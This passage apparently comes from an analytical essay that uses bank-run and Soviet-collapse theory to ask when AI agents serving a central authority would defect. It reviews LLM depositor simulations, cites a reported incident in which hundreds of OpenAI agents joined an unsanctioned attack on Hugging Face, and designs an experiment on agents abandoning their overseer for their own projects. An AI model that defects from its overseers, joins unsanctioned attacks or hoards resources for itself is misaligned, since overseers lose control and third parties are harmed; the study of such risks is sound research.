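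The coalition's success also has a mechanical explanation, because the software blocked members from withdrawing. A bank that fails only after withdrawals of 8.48 is safe once members have locked in the other 6.52, and coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 in the first round. Fu and colleagues also found that games succeeded 82 per cent of the time when more than 45 per cent of the money was committed within three rounds, compared with 37 per cent when the share was 10 per cent or less. For a bank, 45 per cent is just above the share that makes failure impossible as long as members stay.

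Expectations also seem to have mattered, because depositors outside the coalition became less inclined to withdraw too. Their reported probability of withdrawing stayed near 20 per cent. Under the unpaid agreement, one Claude Sonnet 5 depositor put its probability at 5 per cent, citing the committed total.

A Soviet minister could not have used this remedy. The software in the simulation enforced every promise, but his directors could break a promise of loyalty, and they increasingly doubted that anyone would punish them.

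### Identical copies that disagree

Every group in both studies consisted of copies of a single model, so neither study can show whether copies coordinate better than a mix of different models. Fu and colleagues' results show that copies can fail to coordinate. If all 15 depositors had waited, each would have received 1.114 per unit, compared with an average of about 0.93 if they had all run at once. A copy that treated its choice as a choice for all of them would have waited, but the instructions did not mention that the other depositors were copies, so the models had no particular reason to do so.

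Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, looked more closely at how copies form beliefs about one another. Thirty copies of the model DeepSeek R1 each held one share in a fund of 50 shares, and the owners of the other 20 never sold. A copy that redeemed its share received 1. If *W* investors redeemed, a copy that stayed received

2θ(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments and 1.25 reflects the loss from selling assets in a hurry. An investor should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. In between, the right choice depends on them. At θ = 0.55, for example, staying pays better only if no more than 13 others redeem.

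When every copy knew θ exactly, all of them chose correctly outside the middle range, but they split within it. The copies had the same instructions and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs of the model still led them to different beliefs. Copies stayed if they expected the others to settle on the best outcome, and redeemed if they thought the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or if they prepared for the worst. An AI subordinate therefore cannot assume that its copies will choose as it does, even when they all have the same information.

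In another version, each copy saw only its own estimate of θ, which could be wrong by up to 0.05. The copies now all reasoned the same way, assuming that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, as in a global game. Redemptions broadly followed the theory, which predicts a switch at about 0.57. In one round at θ = 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates fell on different sides of the cut-off, whereas the theory predicts about 22 redemptions on average.

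If AI subordinates behaved the same way, a ruler could make them less predictable by publishing an exact account of his own strength. Private estimates would make their behaviour easier to forecast, but a ruler whose strength was below the cut-off would be no safer.

Anand and colleagues also tested much simpler programs that learn by trial and error. These redeemed far too often when the fund could default. Suppose the fund pays 2 with a probability of 60 per cent and nothing otherwise, so staying is worth 1.2 on average, while redeeming is worth 1. The program lowers its estimate of the value of staying by a tenth after each default. Two defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.2 to 0.97, and the program switches to redeeming. It then rarely tries staying again, so it seldom corrects its estimate. An AI subordinate that learned this way might desert a sound centre after a few missed payments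 in a row.

### Playing a depositor

Fu and colleagues told each model that it was "simulating the behavior of a single depositor". A model trained on thousands of accounts of bank runs may just imitate them. Anand and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since they got similar results after removing the financial story from their instructions. But some of the model copies with private estimates named the theory of global games in their reasoning, so they may have identified the task as a textbook exercise.

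Language models are also unreliable stand-ins for people. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a survey of synthetic depositors, checked its model's answers against human ones. Rajan and Ruaño compared their model with people in a laboratory experiment and found that it reacted to a riskier bank in the same direction as people did, but its responses varied less. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine freely available models with people playing a repeated cooperation game. The model it selected reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling-off, but matched the finer details of people's behaviour less consistently.

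For a ruler who relies on AI, it matters less whether the models resemble people than whether they would behave the same way at work as in experiments. If an AI subordinate empties the treasury because officials do so in stories, the ruler still loses the money. But behaviour copied from stories should depend heavily on how closely the situation resembles a story, so a change of wording might remove it.

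The experiments had two of the four premises of a run built in, since the models acting as depositors gained more from withdrawing when others withdrew and were unsure what the others would do. The models owned nothing, so the experimenters supplied the other two premises by assigning each model a deposit and telling it to care about the money. Unlike the Soviet officials, the models served no ruler and broke no rule by withdrawing. With no penalty for withdrawing, no model had a reason to let others go first.

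AI agents have also misbehaved together outside such games. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face the month before. This was collective misconduct but not a run, because METR found that the main motive seemed to be learning how a test was scored, and a good score is worth having only if somebody is still there to award it.

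### An experiment on AI subordinates

A test of the Soviet mechanism would need agents that could gain from outlasting the central authority they served. In a closed simulation, 20 agents could each manage a store of computing time for the authority. Each would also have its own long project, such as a set of mathematical problems, that needed computing time and continued after the authority fell. A loyal agent would receive 12 hours of computing time if the authority survived and nothing if it fell. A defector would keep the 14 hours in its store but lose 16 if the authority survived and caught it.

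In the first stage, the experimenters would tell a single agent what the others had done, how many defectors the centre could catch, and how likely the centre was to fall. The formula used for Soviet officials also gives the agent's break-even beliefs.

| Condition | Other defectors | Expected fine | Chance that the centre falls | Break-even belief | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure centre | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.5 | Stay |
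| Slight doubt | 0 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Stay |
| News of defections only | 15 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Overstretched enforcement | 15 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.125 | Defect |
| Failing centre | 15 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Defect |

An agent that defects from a secure centre is stealing, whatever it expects. If it stays when there is slight doubt about the centre but defects when it hears that others have, it is imitating them, since neither the fine nor the centre's prospects have changed. An agent that defects only when enforcement is overstretched would be relying on safety in numbers. Solnick's theory requires agents to defect also from a failing centre that can still punish every one of them.

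The second stage would test whether defections spread. All 20 agents would choose freely for ten rounds, without being told the odds, and the centre would fall if too few kept working for it. However many agents defected, the centre could catch them all as long as it survived. In half the groups, chosen at random, the experimenters would make three agents defect at the start. Only some groups would see who had defected.

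In a further set of groups, the agents would know that an outside fund guaranteed the centre's survival. If the three planted defections set off many more in the ordinary groups but few in the guaranteed ones, fear of the centre's fall would be the likely cause. If defections spread equally in both, the agents would be imitating one another. Half the agents could also be asked each round how likely they thought the centre was to fall. The other half would not be asked, in case the question made them nervous.

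To avoid the weaknesses of the earlier studies, experimenters should have agents choose actions instead of reporting probabilities, and the instructions should not mention banks or suggest when to leave. Some groups should consist of copies of one model and others of several models, and some of the copies should know that they are copies. Experimenters should also vary the size of the groups, since *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) points out that it is important to know whether adding agents stops changing a group's behavior beyond a certain size.

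Each condition would need far more than five groups. If none of five centres survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as 43 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, compared with 7 per cent if none of 50 survives.

The experimenters would have given the agents their own projects, so even a clear result would apply only to AI subordinates that have such projects. A last set of groups could therefore contain agents whose only goal was the centre's. These agents should ignore the computing time and stay, unless they found evidence that the centre had abandoned the goal.
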